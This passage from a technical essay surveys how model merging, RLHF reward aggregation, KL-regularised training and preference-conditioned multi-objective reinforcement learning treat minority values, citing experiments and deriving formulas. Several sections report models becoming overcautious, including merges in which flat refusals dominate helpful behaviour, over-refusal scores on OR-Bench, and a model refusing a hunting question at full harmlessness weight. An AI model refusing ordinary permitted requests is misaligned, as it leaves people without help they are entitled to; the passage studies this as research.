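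An actual merge can be less balanced than that. In *Sequential Preference Optimization*, Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) deliberately made the conflict severe by adding flat refusals to their training data as examples of harmless but unhelpful answers. They trained one copy of Llama 2 for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then merged them. They also trained a model on the two goals in sequence, with a constraint to preserve the first, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the other models. The table shows how often this sequentially trained model won, so a higher number means a weaker opponent. The two single-goal models' figures are for the 7-billion-parameter versions, and the 13-billion-parameter versions give the same ranking.

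| Opponent | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only for helpfulness | 47.7% | 65.8% |
| Trained only for harmlessness | 68.6% | 46.3% |
| Merge of the two | 79.0% | 41.2% |

Judged against this common opponent, the merged model was both less helpful and more harmless than the harmless model alone, rather than falling between its components. Lou and colleagues conclude that the harmless model dominated the merge, possibly because refusals follow a simpler pattern than helpful answers.

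One model of each kind went into the merge, yet the helpful behaviour nearly disappeared, which suggests that numbers alone don't decide which behaviour survives. A single cautious model among five might therefore have disproportionate influence, although it would make up a smaller share of the merge than in this experiment. It could also have disproportionately little influence if the majority's behaviour is simpler. For example, four models that recommend professional care in a standard phrase might overwhelm a fifth whose advice depends on the family's circumstances.

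Lou and colleagues also merged two reward models, which score answers instead of writing them. The helpful model picked the more helpful of two answers 67.1% of the time, but the more harmless answer only 37.1% of the time. The harmless model scored 35.4% on helpfulness and 71.0% on harmlessness. Each did worse on the other's goal than the 50% expected from guessing, so their preferences were opposed. The merged model scored 51.2% on helpfulness and 48.2% on harmlessness, which means it had practically no preference on either goal.

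In a further test, they merged four models trained for helpfulness, correctness, coherence and verbosity. Their sequential method beat this merge in 53% to 74% of comparisons, depending on the quality judged. The researchers designed the method that won these comparisons, but the results for the reward models do not depend on it.

### Merging models or mixing the data

A developer can train one model on all the preference data instead of training several models and merging them. Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They trained five models on data chosen for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, or two of these at once, then merged them using twelve established methods and a new one, RESM. RESM keeps the strongest patterns in each layer's weight changes and gives more influence to models with unusually large changes.

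Their overall measure is the average percentage improvement in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness over the starting model. The table also gives scores on OR-Bench, a refusal benchmark that makes up half of the harmlessness score. Higher is better in every column.

| Model | Overall gain, Llama-3 | Overall gain, Mistral | OR-Bench, Llama-3 | OR-Bench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 27.0 | 74.7 |
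| Component trained for helpfulness and harmlessness | 9.7% | −2.4% | 58.9 | 86.1 |
| Best data mixture | 10.2% | 1.5% | 50.1 | 75.3 |
| Simple average | 7.4% | 0.0% | 41.5 | 72.9 |
| Rewarded soup | 9.6% | −0.2% | 50.1 | 72.5 |
| TIES | 0.5% | 1.0% | 29.1 | 81.1 |
| RESM | 15.0% | 3.4% | 69.3 | 80.3 |

The best merge beat the best data mixture on both base models, but simple averaging and rewarded soups did not. The large gain on Llama-3 came mainly from one benchmark, OR-Bench, where RESM raised the score by 42 points. The score on SaladBench, a direct safety test that makes up the other half of the harmlessness score, fell from 91.2 to 89.9.

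The OR-Bench scores also show how much of a behaviour survived merging when one component had it much more strongly than the rest. On Llama-3, the component trained for helpfulness and harmlessness scored 58.9, and no other component scored above 42.1. The simple average retained 45% of that component's improvement over the starting model, and TIES retained only 7%. On Mistral, TIES retained 57%, whereas the simple average scored below the starting model. These percentages are approximate because the other components also affect the scores, but they show that whether a merging method keeps a behaviour or nearly erases it can depend on the base model.

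Some of the goals conflicted before any merging. On Mistral, training for honesty lowered the harmlessness score by 5.2%, and training for harmlessness lowered the honesty score by 5.1%. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that merging does harm most often when the components' tasks pull training in conflicting directions.

### Personalities

In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) ran the experiment closest to merging characters. They fine-tuned ten copies of Llama-3.1-8B on dialogues, one for the high end and one for the low end of each of five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They then added the resulting task vectors to the original model at different strengths and gave each merged model a personality interview, which GPT scored on a five-point scale.

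This worked well for one trait at a time. The correlation between the vector's strength and the interview score was above 0.9, and agreeableness could range from 1.1 to 4.9. Adding five vectors together, one for each trait, lowered the average correlation to 0.58. Neuroticism was the hardest to control, with a correlation of 0.42. TIES did not change the average, but randomly deleting half of each vector's changes and doubling the rest raised it to 0.65.

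Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to overlap between the vectors. All ten point partly in the same direction, probably because each also contains a general change towards conversational self-description. The drop may also be partly due to the narrower range of strengths they tested on combined vectors, since a narrower range tends to lower a correlation by itself. They varied single vectors from 0.1 to 2.0, but when combining five they kept each between 0.1 and 0.4, because models followed instructions less well when the strengths added up to more than 2.

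Describing all five traits in the prompt gave a correlation of 0.83, far higher than any of the merges. In free writing, where the researchers measured word choice instead of interview answers, the best merge and the prompt were about equal, at 0.30 and 0.29. Merging therefore leaves some of each personality in the model, but a developer who wants a particular combination may do better to describe it in the prompt.

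These traits are compatible, since a person can be both open and conscientious. None of the merges combined the high and low ends of the same trait, which would be closer to merging models that disagree about what a son owes his mother. The work on languages does not test this either, because it measures whether a merged model can use a language, not whose values the model expresses in that language.

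### Keeping safety and character through a merge

Merging can make a model behave worse while leaving its knowledge almost intact. Guo and colleagues merged three versions of Qwen-14B, one fine-tuned for general knowledge, one for truthfulness and one for avoiding social bias. Simple averaging lowered the knowledge score from 68.4 to 67.1, the truthfulness score from 54.4 to 50.0, and the score on BBQ, a test of social bias, from 93.5 to 82.3. Task arithmetic, another merging method, lowered the BBQ score to 78.2. This is probably because all three versions inherited most of their knowledge from the base model, while the answers on social bias depended more on one version's training.

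Merging can also add safety behaviour to a model. In *BYOL*, Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) trained models for Chichewa and Māori from a base model without instruction tuning. They then added the task vector of the developer's own instruction-tuned version, partly to carry over its safety behaviour. They set the strength of each vector separately, so the instruction-tuned version did not have to be given equal weight.

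Other methods try to repair the merged model afterwards. *CoMerge* (2026) trains it to prefer the original expert's answers to those of a plain task-arithmetic merge, and loss of safety is one of the problems it targets. The paper acknowledges that the expert's answer is not always better. The approach also assumes that each prompt has one expert, which doesn't fit the question about the ailing mother, since that has five.

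Guo and colleagues' own method stores a compressed record of how each component differs from the merged model and adds the relevant one back when the model runs. Each record is about 1% of the model's size. This restored the BBQ score to 92.9 and the average of the eight image classifiers to 90.2%, both within about half a point of the separate models. The method works much like a routed reference with compressed components, so the program must identify the task. For five models with different values, the records would add only about 5% to the storage, but someone would still have to decide which one to use when the son asks his question.

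## What happens to minority preferences when they are trained into one reward

A developer can combine people's preferences before training instead of distilling or merging separate models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people from every community compare answers, the developer fits one scoring rule to all their choices, and reinforcement learning trains one policy on that rule. Minority preferences can lose influence both when the choices are combined into one score and when the policy is trained on it. In the example of the ailing mother, the scoring rule can capture B's 20% support exactly, and training can still reduce B to one answer in a million.

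### From pairwise choices to one score

The scoring rule is usually a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Developers rarely ask people for that number. They show each person two answers and record which one the person prefers. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the choices to the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

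Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, either answer is equally likely to be chosen, and each extra point of difference multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring answer by about 2.7. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Suppose 1,000 people compare A and B, and 800 choose A. The best-fitting reward r gives A odds of four to one, so r(A) − r(B) = log 4, about 1.39. Only the difference matters, because adding 10 to both rewards would fit the choices equally well. Disagreement on this scale is common. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, cite two earlier projects with disagreement rates of 37% and 23%, even among trained labellers.

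The Bradley–Terry model treats all the choices as if they came from one source. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, work out what happens when they come from several groups. If group u supplies a share η(u) of the comparisons and prefers A to B with probability pᵤ, the fitted probability is

p = Σ η(u) pᵤ

Fitting one reward model to pooled preferences minimises a forward KL, so the result is again the arithmetic mixture. The minority still affects the scores, but the scores no longer show who disagreed with whom. If four of five equal-sized communities always choose A and the fifth always chooses B, A is chosen 80% of the time. The same 80% results if every member of all five communities chooses A four times out of five.

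### How far the shared score is from a group's own

Chakraborty and colleagues then prove a minimum distance between the shared reward model and the one that would suit a particular group. They assume that the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and answer. If φ stands for the weights fitted to everyone and φᵤ for the weights fitted to group u alone, their lemma is

‖φ − φᵤ‖ ≥ ε(1 − η(u)) / 4D

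D is an upper limit on the size of the features, and ε measures how distinctive the group is. The distance between two groups is the total variation distance, which is 0 if they choose identically and 1 if they always choose oppositely. If u and j are the two groups whose preferences differ most, ε is u's distance from j minus the next most distant group's distance from j. With only two groups, ε is the distance between them.

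The two-group case shows where the factor 1 − η(u) comes from. If 80% of people always choose A and 20% always choose B, the fitted probability of A is 0.8, which is 0.2 away from the majority's probability of 1 and 0.8 away from the minority's probability of 0. A group's distance from the average is its distance from the other group multiplied by the other group's share, 1 − η(u).

A theorem extends this to the trained policy. It compares how well group u does, by its own reward, under the shared policy and under the best policy for that group:

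gap ≥ λε(1 − η(u)) / (64β²LD²)

β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. λ is small when some changes to the weights barely affect the scores, and L is one divided by the smallest probability the policy assigns to any response. The theorem also assumes unlimited comparison data and training that finds the best policy. The proof squares the lemma's bound, but the published formula leaves ε(1 − η(u)) unsquared. Squaring that term makes the guaranteed gap smaller, though the gap still grows as the group becomes more distinctive and as its share shrinks.

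Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, since no single reward can suit groups that disagree. The result doesn't show that the minority's answer disappears. A full response can have a tiny probability, which makes L enormous and the guaranteed gap close to zero. The bound also gives no information about two small groups equally far from the rest, because ε is then zero.

In the first experiment, the small language model GPT-2 learned to write film reviews from simulated preferences, which favored the more positive text in 80% of the data and the shorter text in the other 20%. With one reward model, GPT-2 learned to write very positive reviews but did not learn to keep them short. The minority preference was lost even though a review can easily be both short and positive.

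The second experiment measured reward models directly. GPT-4 simulated two groups of users, one that wanted answers a primary-school pupil could follow and another that wanted answers only a doctoral student could follow. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows the accuracy a developer would see on test data with the same mix of users.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Accuracy on the same mix |
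|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1, the reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than chance. Overall accuracy was the same as with equal groups, so a developer who checked only that figure would miss the problem. The experiments tested preferences about style and difficulty, not moral or political values.

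### The policy that a KL penalty produces

Maximising the reward alone would give every answer to the majority. Xiao and colleagues illustrate this with a split of 51% to 49%: the first answer has a slightly higher score, so a policy that only maximises the score never gives the second. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model that reinforcement learning starts from. Training maximises

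Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

where π(y) is the policy's probability for answer y and π_ref(y) is the reference model's. The second sum is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model.

The best policy follows in two steps. First, write r(y) as β log exp(r(y)/β) and move it inside the other logarithm. The objective becomes

β log Z − β KL(π‖π*), where π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

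and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Next, note that the first term does not depend on the policy and that the divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when the policy equals π*. In effect, the policy imitates an imaginary teacher, π*, under reverse KL, the same loss that most on-policy distillation uses.

Z cancels when one answer's probability is divided by another's. For the son's question, where exp(r(B) − r(A)) is one quarter, this leaves

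π*(B) / π*(A) = [π_ref(B) / π_ref(A)] × (1/4)^(1/β)

The table shows how often the best policy gives B when the reward model has correctly learned the 80/20 split.

| β | Reference model gives A and B equally often | Reference model gives A 95% of the time | Reference model gives B 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 2.6% | 90% |
| 1 | 20% | 1.3% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.3% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 1 in a million | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 55,000 |

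B keeps its 20% share in only one cell of the table. A smaller β exaggerates the majority's lead, and a reference model that favours one answer shifts the result towards it. At β = 1, a reference model that favours A by 95 to 5 reduces B to 1.3%, although a fifth of the people asked prefer it. A reference model that strongly favours B can make B the more common answer, but A overtakes it when β falls below about 0.47.

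The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Developers often set β very low, and GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe 0.001 as a common value. With that setting, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better answer about 10⁴³ times as probable as an alternative that was equally probable under the reference model. Even the 51/49 split would leave the less preferred answer with a probability of less than 1 in 10¹⁷.

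*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to contradict this. It proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, the concentration of a policy on one or a few answers, because π* gives some probability to every answer that the reference model can produce. The proof is correct, but it holds even if that probability is one in a million, which no user would distinguish from zero.

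The same formula applies when developers fit a separate reward for each group and take a weighted sum. Adding rewards inside the exponential multiplies the corresponding policies, so the best policy is the normalised geometric mean of the policies each reward would produce alone. Distilling those policies into one student with reverse KL ideally gives the same policy, which favours a confident majority.

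### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the trained policy virtually ignores minority preferences. They mainly argue that this can happen even with a perfect reward model. Better data and more representative labellers would correct the reward scores, but the reference model would still distort the result. The reference model has not yet been trained on human preferences, so its biases may not match anyone's preferences.

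One experiment compared the probabilities that reference models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, gave to two responses they had generated for each prompt. The reference model very often gave one response almost all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Length may explain this. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long response is usually far less probable than a short one.

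This evidence concerns individual responses, though, and many different responses can express the same view. The model could tell the son to "take her in" in thousands of different wordings, each extremely improbable, that together make up a fifth of its answers. The imbalance between two particular responses therefore overstates the imbalance between two views. The table above requires the total probability of all the responses that recommend B, which the experiment did not measure.

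Xiao and colleagues prove that replacing the KL penalty with another measure from a broad family of distances called f-divergences does not remove the bias. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) nevertheless propose f-divergences as a remedy for lost diversity in models trained on problems with checkable answers. The two positions are compatible because the goals differ. Staying close to the reference model helps a model keep the range of solutions it can already produce, but it helps a model match the views of a population only if the reference model already matched them.

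### Collapse between equally rewarded answers

A developer might try to protect B by giving both answers full marks, for example with a rule that rewards any practical and respectful reply to the son. With equal rewards, the exponential terms cancel, and the ratio of B to A under π* is the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If B made up 5% of the acceptable answers at the start, it still does at the end. GX-Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) conclude that the objective itself specifies a concentrated policy under common settings. More exploration or a better optimiser would only bring the model closer to that policy.

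One experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B to write "1" or "2" at random, with a reward of 1 for either number. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single answer, usually "1", which the original model already favoured. This collapse is more severe than the formula predicts. Under π*, "2" should have kept its original share, so either that share was already tiny or the training process caused a further loss.

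Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation for such a loss. They leave the penalty aside and study training that simply raises the average reward. A policy learns about an answer only when it produces that answer, so frequent answers receive larger updates. For answers i and j, they derive

rate of change of log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

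where p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's average reward. Suppose A has a probability of 60%, B 20% and a bad answer 20%, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.2. A's update is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and B's is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. A pulls ahead although the two are equally good. Later updates shrink as the bad answer becomes rarer, but A's remain larger than B's, so its lead keeps growing.

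Sinha and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that this makes collapse unavoidable even when rewards are equal. If every answer the policy can give earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the equation predicts no change. Collapse occurs only if some worse answers remain or the samples vary randomly. A KL penalty also softens the collapse by pulling the policy back towards the reference model, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge.

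They also ran a small experiment in which an agent moved across a grid to one of two destinations with equal rewards. Thirty-five paths led to the first destination and seven to the second. With ordinary training, the agent reached both early on but ended up going to the first almost every time. If all paths were equally likely at the start, a policy that kept the original ratio would have gone to the second about one time in six.

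GX-Chen and colleagues therefore attribute the loss to the best possible policy, which is already concentrated and which perfect training would reach. Sinha and colleagues attribute it to the training process, in which an early lead grows whether or not the best policy requires it. With an 80/20 reward and a small β, reaching the best policy is enough to eliminate B. With equal rewards, the best policy preserves B's original share, so only the training process can explain why B falls below it.

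Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, adds that a model may be unable to represent the best policy. In his example, there were 27 possible sequences of three symbols, and the nine that began and ended with the same symbol earned a reward. The model chose the last symbol without access to the first, so it could not learn the rule in general. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on three sequences that repeat one symbol throughout. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one. The same model could have covered the nine valid sequences much better, but the version with the best coverage, measured by forward KL, would have produced valid sequences only 39% of the time.

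When Dymetman gave the model access to all the earlier symbols, so that it could represent the best policy, ordinary gradient training still collapsed at small β. This supports the view that the result depends on the training process as well as on which policy is optimal. All of these tests concern rule-following or simple choices, not values.

### What it costs to keep the minority's answer

Suppose 80% of users want answer A, 20% want answer B, and each user asks once. If the model doesn't know who is asking, it can give B more often only by giving A less often.

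| Share of answers that are B | Majority users who get A | Minority users who get B | All users who get the answer they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 20% | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Complete collapse gives the highest average satisfaction, so a developer who wants to keep B must aim for something else. A model that receives each user's preferred weighting as an input could avoid this trade-off. The repairs below don't use that input, and they differ in which row they aim for.

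**Raising the reward of the worst-off group.** Chakraborty and colleagues fit several reward models by assigning each user to the model that best explains that user's choices, refitting each model to its users, and repeating. In their tests, this sorted all the users correctly by the fourth round. They then train the policy on whichever group's objective is currently lowest. For two groups with exactly opposite preferences and an even reference model, this leads to the 50% row, however small the minority is.

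In practice, the majority lost little or nothing. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answer over that of the original model, Tulu2-7B. Each cell gives the majority's figure first, then the minority's.

| Preferences of the two groups | One reward, equal groups | One reward, 10:1 | Worst-off group first |
|---|---|---|---|
| simple / expert-level | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% | 57.5% / 60.0% |
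| concise / detailed | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% |
| friendly / unfriendly | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |

Training on one reward with a 10:1 mix made the model worse for the minority than it was before training. The new method scored 10 to 15 points higher for the minority than that result. But it seems to have learned its reward models from equal groups, so the fairer comparison is with the first column of figures, where the gain is 2 to 8 points. Each figure is based on only 50 prompts. The same model also beat the original on both friendliness and unfriendliness, so general quality probably influenced the judge.

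The method also has difficulty with real disagreements because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. Adding a constant to one group's scores can change which group counts as worst off. Someone has to put the groups on a common scale, which means deciding how to compare one community's dissatisfaction with another's.

**Matching preference shares.** Xiao and colleagues aim for the 20% row. They replace the KL penalty with a bonus of −log π(y), which rewards the policy for spreading its probability. The best policy is then proportional to exp(r(y)), so B gets exactly the share the reward model implies, and the reference model has no influence. They prove that no other bonus based on the policy's own probabilities has this property, except those that differ only by terms that don't affect the result.

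Applying the bonus directly damaged the text, because nearly all possible strings of tokens are nonsense and the bonus encourages those too. Perplexity, which is usually low for natural text, rose from about 7 to 2,344 for OPT-1.3B. Xiao and colleagues therefore use the bonus only where the reference model's probability is above a threshold and keep the ordinary penalty elsewhere. As a result, the answers at greatest risk, those to which the reference model assigns very low probability, get the least protection.

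This change reduced the mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. In the Llama run, perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6 and the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens. The responses also had lower entropy, one measure of variety, so matching preferences more closely did not make them more diverse overall. The researchers did not report whether people liked the answers.

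**Rescaling rewards.** GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards so that the best policy gives every good answer equally often. They use the good answer with the highest probability under the reference model as an anchor. Every other good answer gets the anchor's reward plus a bonus of β times the logarithm of the ratio between the anchor's probability and its own. If the anchor, A, is 19 times as probable as B, then B's bonus is β log 19, which exactly cancels A's advantage.

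Many of the "1" or "2" runs then produced both numbers about equally often without losing accuracy. In a test on creative questions with Qwen3-1.7B, the modified algorithm's answers scored slightly lower than the unmodified algorithm's on the reward used in training (15.3 to 15.4, compared with 15.6), but higher on a separate reward model (1.45 to 1.60, compared with 1.28). The number of distinct kinds of answer rose from 3.9 to between 4.1 and 4.6, but a measure of diversity in meaning hardly changed.

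For contested advice, the result depends on which answers count as good. If B clears the threshold, it rises to 50% and the majority bears the full loss shown in the table. If B falls just short, it gets no boost. On tasks without a checkable answer, the researchers set the threshold at an upper percentile of the sampled rewards, which an answer preferred by only a fifth of people could easily miss.

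Sinha and colleagues use inverse probability scaling, which divides each answer's reward by the answer's share of the current batch of samples. If 12 of 16 samples give A and 4 give B, and both earn 1, A's reward becomes 1.33 and B's becomes 4. This cancels the advantage of being frequent, and training settles where each answer's probability is proportional to its original reward.

On three sets of reasoning problems with many valid solutions, the share of those solutions that a trained model could find rose from 16% to 44% for problems about causes, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional structures, and from 10% to 61% for logical rules. These figures don't count wrong samples, so any loss in average accuracy is unclear. In a test on designing molecules, the method found 7,371 distinct molecules above a quality threshold, compared with 5,695 for the standard method.

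Making probability proportional to reward can also lower average quality. If one excellent answer earns 1 and a hundred mediocre ones earn 0.1 each, the mediocre answers together receive 91% of the probability. The method also requires a reward scale with a meaningful zero, which Bradley–Terry scores lack. If A scores 1.39 and B scores 0, B gets no probability, but adding 10 to both scores gives B 47% without changing the preferences the scores represent.

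The correction works only on answers that appear in the batch. If B's probability has fallen to 1%, a batch of 16 samples has about a 15% chance of including it. The program must also detect when two responses give the same answer, which is easy for a molecule but not for advice. If it counted "take your mother in" and "pay a carer to visit her" as one answer, it would protect them only as a pair, and the first could still disappear.

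## Whether one policy can hold several value settings and switch between them

The repairs in the previous section give every user the same mix of answers. A model that takes a user's value priorities as input could instead give A to the majority and B to the minority. Researchers build such models with multi-objective reinforcement learning, a method they first developed mainly for control tasks such as steering robots and have more recently applied to language models.

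### Separate rewards and a weighted total

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, each response receives one score per objective, and researchers judge a policy by its average score on each. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the Pareto front as the set of policies that no other policy dominates.

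Training usually needs a single number, so most developers use a weighted total of the scores for each value, a method called linear scalarisation. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) objects that a high score on one value can then hide a serious violation of another.

### Why a fixed weighting can miss a compromise

Suppose a developer scores answers to the son's question on individual choice and on family duty. Professional care (A) scores 1 on choice and 0 on duty. Taking the mother in (B) scores 0 and 1. Paying a carer to visit her (C) scores 0.4 on both. None of the three dominates another. On a graph with one objective on each axis, C lies below the straight line from A to B, so the front curves inwards there. No fixed weighting selects C, for the following reasons:

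1. If individual choice has weight w, an answer's total is w times its choice score plus (1 − w) times its duty score. Answers with equal totals lie on a straight line, and the winner is the last answer the line touches as it moves outwards.
2. A's total is w and B's is 1 − w. C's total is 0.4 for every w.
3. Since w and 1 − w add up to one, the larger of them is at least 0.5. Either A or B therefore beats C at every weighting.

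If C scored 0.6 on both objectives, the front would bulge outwards and C would win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

The argument assumes that the policy always gives the same answer. Language models normally draw their answers at random, which makes them stochastic policies. A policy that gives A and B half the time each averages 0.5 on both objectives, so it dominates C, which is then no longer on the front. Mixing two policies can reach any point on the line between them, so the front cannot curve inward. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with finitely many situations and actions, the average scores of all stochastic policies form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents. Every policy on the Pareto front is then optimal for some positive linear weighting. Bao and colleagues state the limit on linear weights without this exception for stochastic policies.

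Mixing doesn't always help. If the developer makes the model always choose its most probable token, the policy is deterministic again. The proof also requires that any mixture of two available policies is itself available, which Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, call an idealisation for any single model. The mixture's score of 0.5 is also an average over many conversations, so a son who asks once gets A or B, never C, the visiting carer. If the developer wants every answer to respect both values to some degree, C may be the better choice, but linear weights will not select it.

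Linear weights also give poor control over the proportions of a mixture. At w = 0.5, every mixture of A and B has the same total, so training could settle on any of them. At w = 0.51, always answering A is best. No weighting makes the mixture with 20% B the single best choice. The KL penalty used in language-model training softens this jump only slightly. Leaving C aside, with β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives A and B equally often, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 produce B 12% of the time, and weights of 0.8 and 0.2 produce it 0.25% of the time.

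Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend Tchebycheff scalarisation, which multiplies the policy's shortfall from the best possible score on each objective by that objective's weight, then minimises the largest result. If the policy gives B with probability q, it falls short by q on choice and by 1 − q on duty. With weights of 0.8 on choice and 0.2 on duty, the larger of 0.8q and 0.2(1 − q) is smallest when the two are equal, at q = 20%. In this example, the probability of B equals the weight on duty. For a deterministic policy with equal weights, the same rule selects C.

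### The weighting as an input

A single preference-conditioned policy can follow different weightings of several rewards, so a developer doesn't have to train a separate model for each weighting. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. During training, the program repeatedly draws a set of weights, gives it to the policy as an input, and uses the same weights to combine the rewards. After training, the user supplies the weights. Rewarded soups also let the user choose a weighting, but they do it by averaging models.

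Lee and colleagues state each objective's weight in the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and add a short description of each objective. They trained Llama-2-7B this way and asked it which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and advised checking local laws and getting a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. Equal weights therefore produced a compromise within one answer instead of random switching between the extremes.

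Conditioning does not necessarily make a policy worse at each setting. In *PCHC* (2026), which trains humanoid robots to walk and to get up after a fall, one conditioned policy performed about as well as policies each trained on a single fixed weighting.

These tests show that a model can produce each behaviour when asked, but not which one it produces when the user states no preference. Someone else then has to choose the weights. The developer could fix them, draw them at random for each conversation, or have another model predict them from the prompt. The son's question gives little basis for a prediction. If the default favours A and only one user in ten states a preference, nine tenths of the users who want B will get A, even though the model can produce B. Drawing the weights at random could restore B's share of the answers to users who state no preference, but the majority would lose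 as much as under the earlier repairs.

A model that changes its answers on request may still represent the requested values inaccurately. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model can change its answer when told a user's demographic group and still rely on a stereotype of that group. A policy can also ignore its preference weights altogether. According to *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026), the usual performance measures can miss this failure.

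### Moving smoothly along the front

A user who changes the weights slightly would expect the behaviour to change slightly. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, prove that this is possible with a smoothed version of Tchebycheff scalarisation. For tasks with finitely many situations and actions, they establish that:

- each set of positive weights leads to exactly one combination of average scores, which lies on the Pareto front;
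- every point on the front corresponds to some set of weights;
- as long as no weight falls below a fixed minimum, the scores change by at most a constant multiple of the change in the weights.

With linear weights, by contrast, many points on the front can tie for the best score, and in practice methods tend to return only the corners. This is compatible with Qiu and colleagues' proof, because the points between the corners are among the optimal solutions, but training doesn't have to end at them.

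The proof covers exact solutions, not neural networks. Kubo and colleagues also built a neural version and tested it on eight standard control tasks, where it had the best average rank for how much of the score space its front covered. They did not test language models.

A neural network can fail to hold several value settings because they all share one set of parameters. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) found that on simulated control tasks, the objectives pulled those parameters in opposing directions in 36% to 53% of training steps. Adding up the weighted objectives before each update cancelled 60% to 65% of the training signal. Some policies conditioned on the weights ended up ignoring them and producing a safe average behaviour at every setting.

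Their remedy has two parts. It limits the size of each objective's update separately before applying the weights, so that less of the signal cancels. It also adds a penalty when the difference in the policy's behaviour at two nearby settings doesn't match the distance between them. The resulting policy covered the front better than earlier methods, including ensembles of up to 200 networks. For values, the average behaviour would be the worst outcome, because the model would still accept a request for B and then answer much as it always does.

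### Which weightings to train on

A conditioned policy also depends on which reward weightings are sampled during training. Most methods maximise the average reward over a fixed distribution of weightings. Lee and colleagues prove that this can sacrifice performance on some weightings. Suppose 90% of the sampled weightings are easy and 10% are hard. One policy scores 1.2 on the easy ones and 0.3 on the hard ones, and another scores 1.0 and 0.5. The first has the higher average, 1.11 against 0.95, so training selects it despite its lower score on the hard weightings.

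Sampling the hard weightings more often would help, but developers don't know in advance which ones are hard. In the experiments, sampling mostly balanced weights was the best of three fixed choices when the objectives were harmlessness and helpfulness. It was the worst for humour and helpfulness, where the model hardly varied its behaviour. Sampling mostly extreme weights restored the range of behaviour for that pair.

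MAESTRO, a method Lee and colleagues published in October 2026, uses an adversary to change the distribution of weights during training. In each round, the program draws some weights, has the model answer, and finds which weightings earn the lowest weighted score. The adversary shifts the distribution towards those, and the model then trains on weights drawn from the new distribution. The adversary scores each answer by its approximate rank within its batch on each objective, so a reward with larger numbers doesn't dominate the choice.

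The table compares this with four other methods on BeaverTails, a set of mostly harmful requests. All of them started from Llama-2-7B. Each score is the weighted reward at the setting where the method did worst, averaged over five runs, so higher is better. The last column gives the training time for harmlessness and helpfulness on one type of GPU.

| Method | Harmless and helpful | Humorous and helpful | GPU hours |
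|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO: weights in the prompt, adversarial draws | 0.76 | 1.08 | 9.0 |
| Panacea: weights set inside the model, fixed draws | 0.32 | 0.20 | 20.4 |
| Rewards-in-Context: target scores in the prompt, fine-tuning | 0.02 | −0.05 | 20.1 |
| Rewarded soups | 0.29 | 0.35 | 18.5 |
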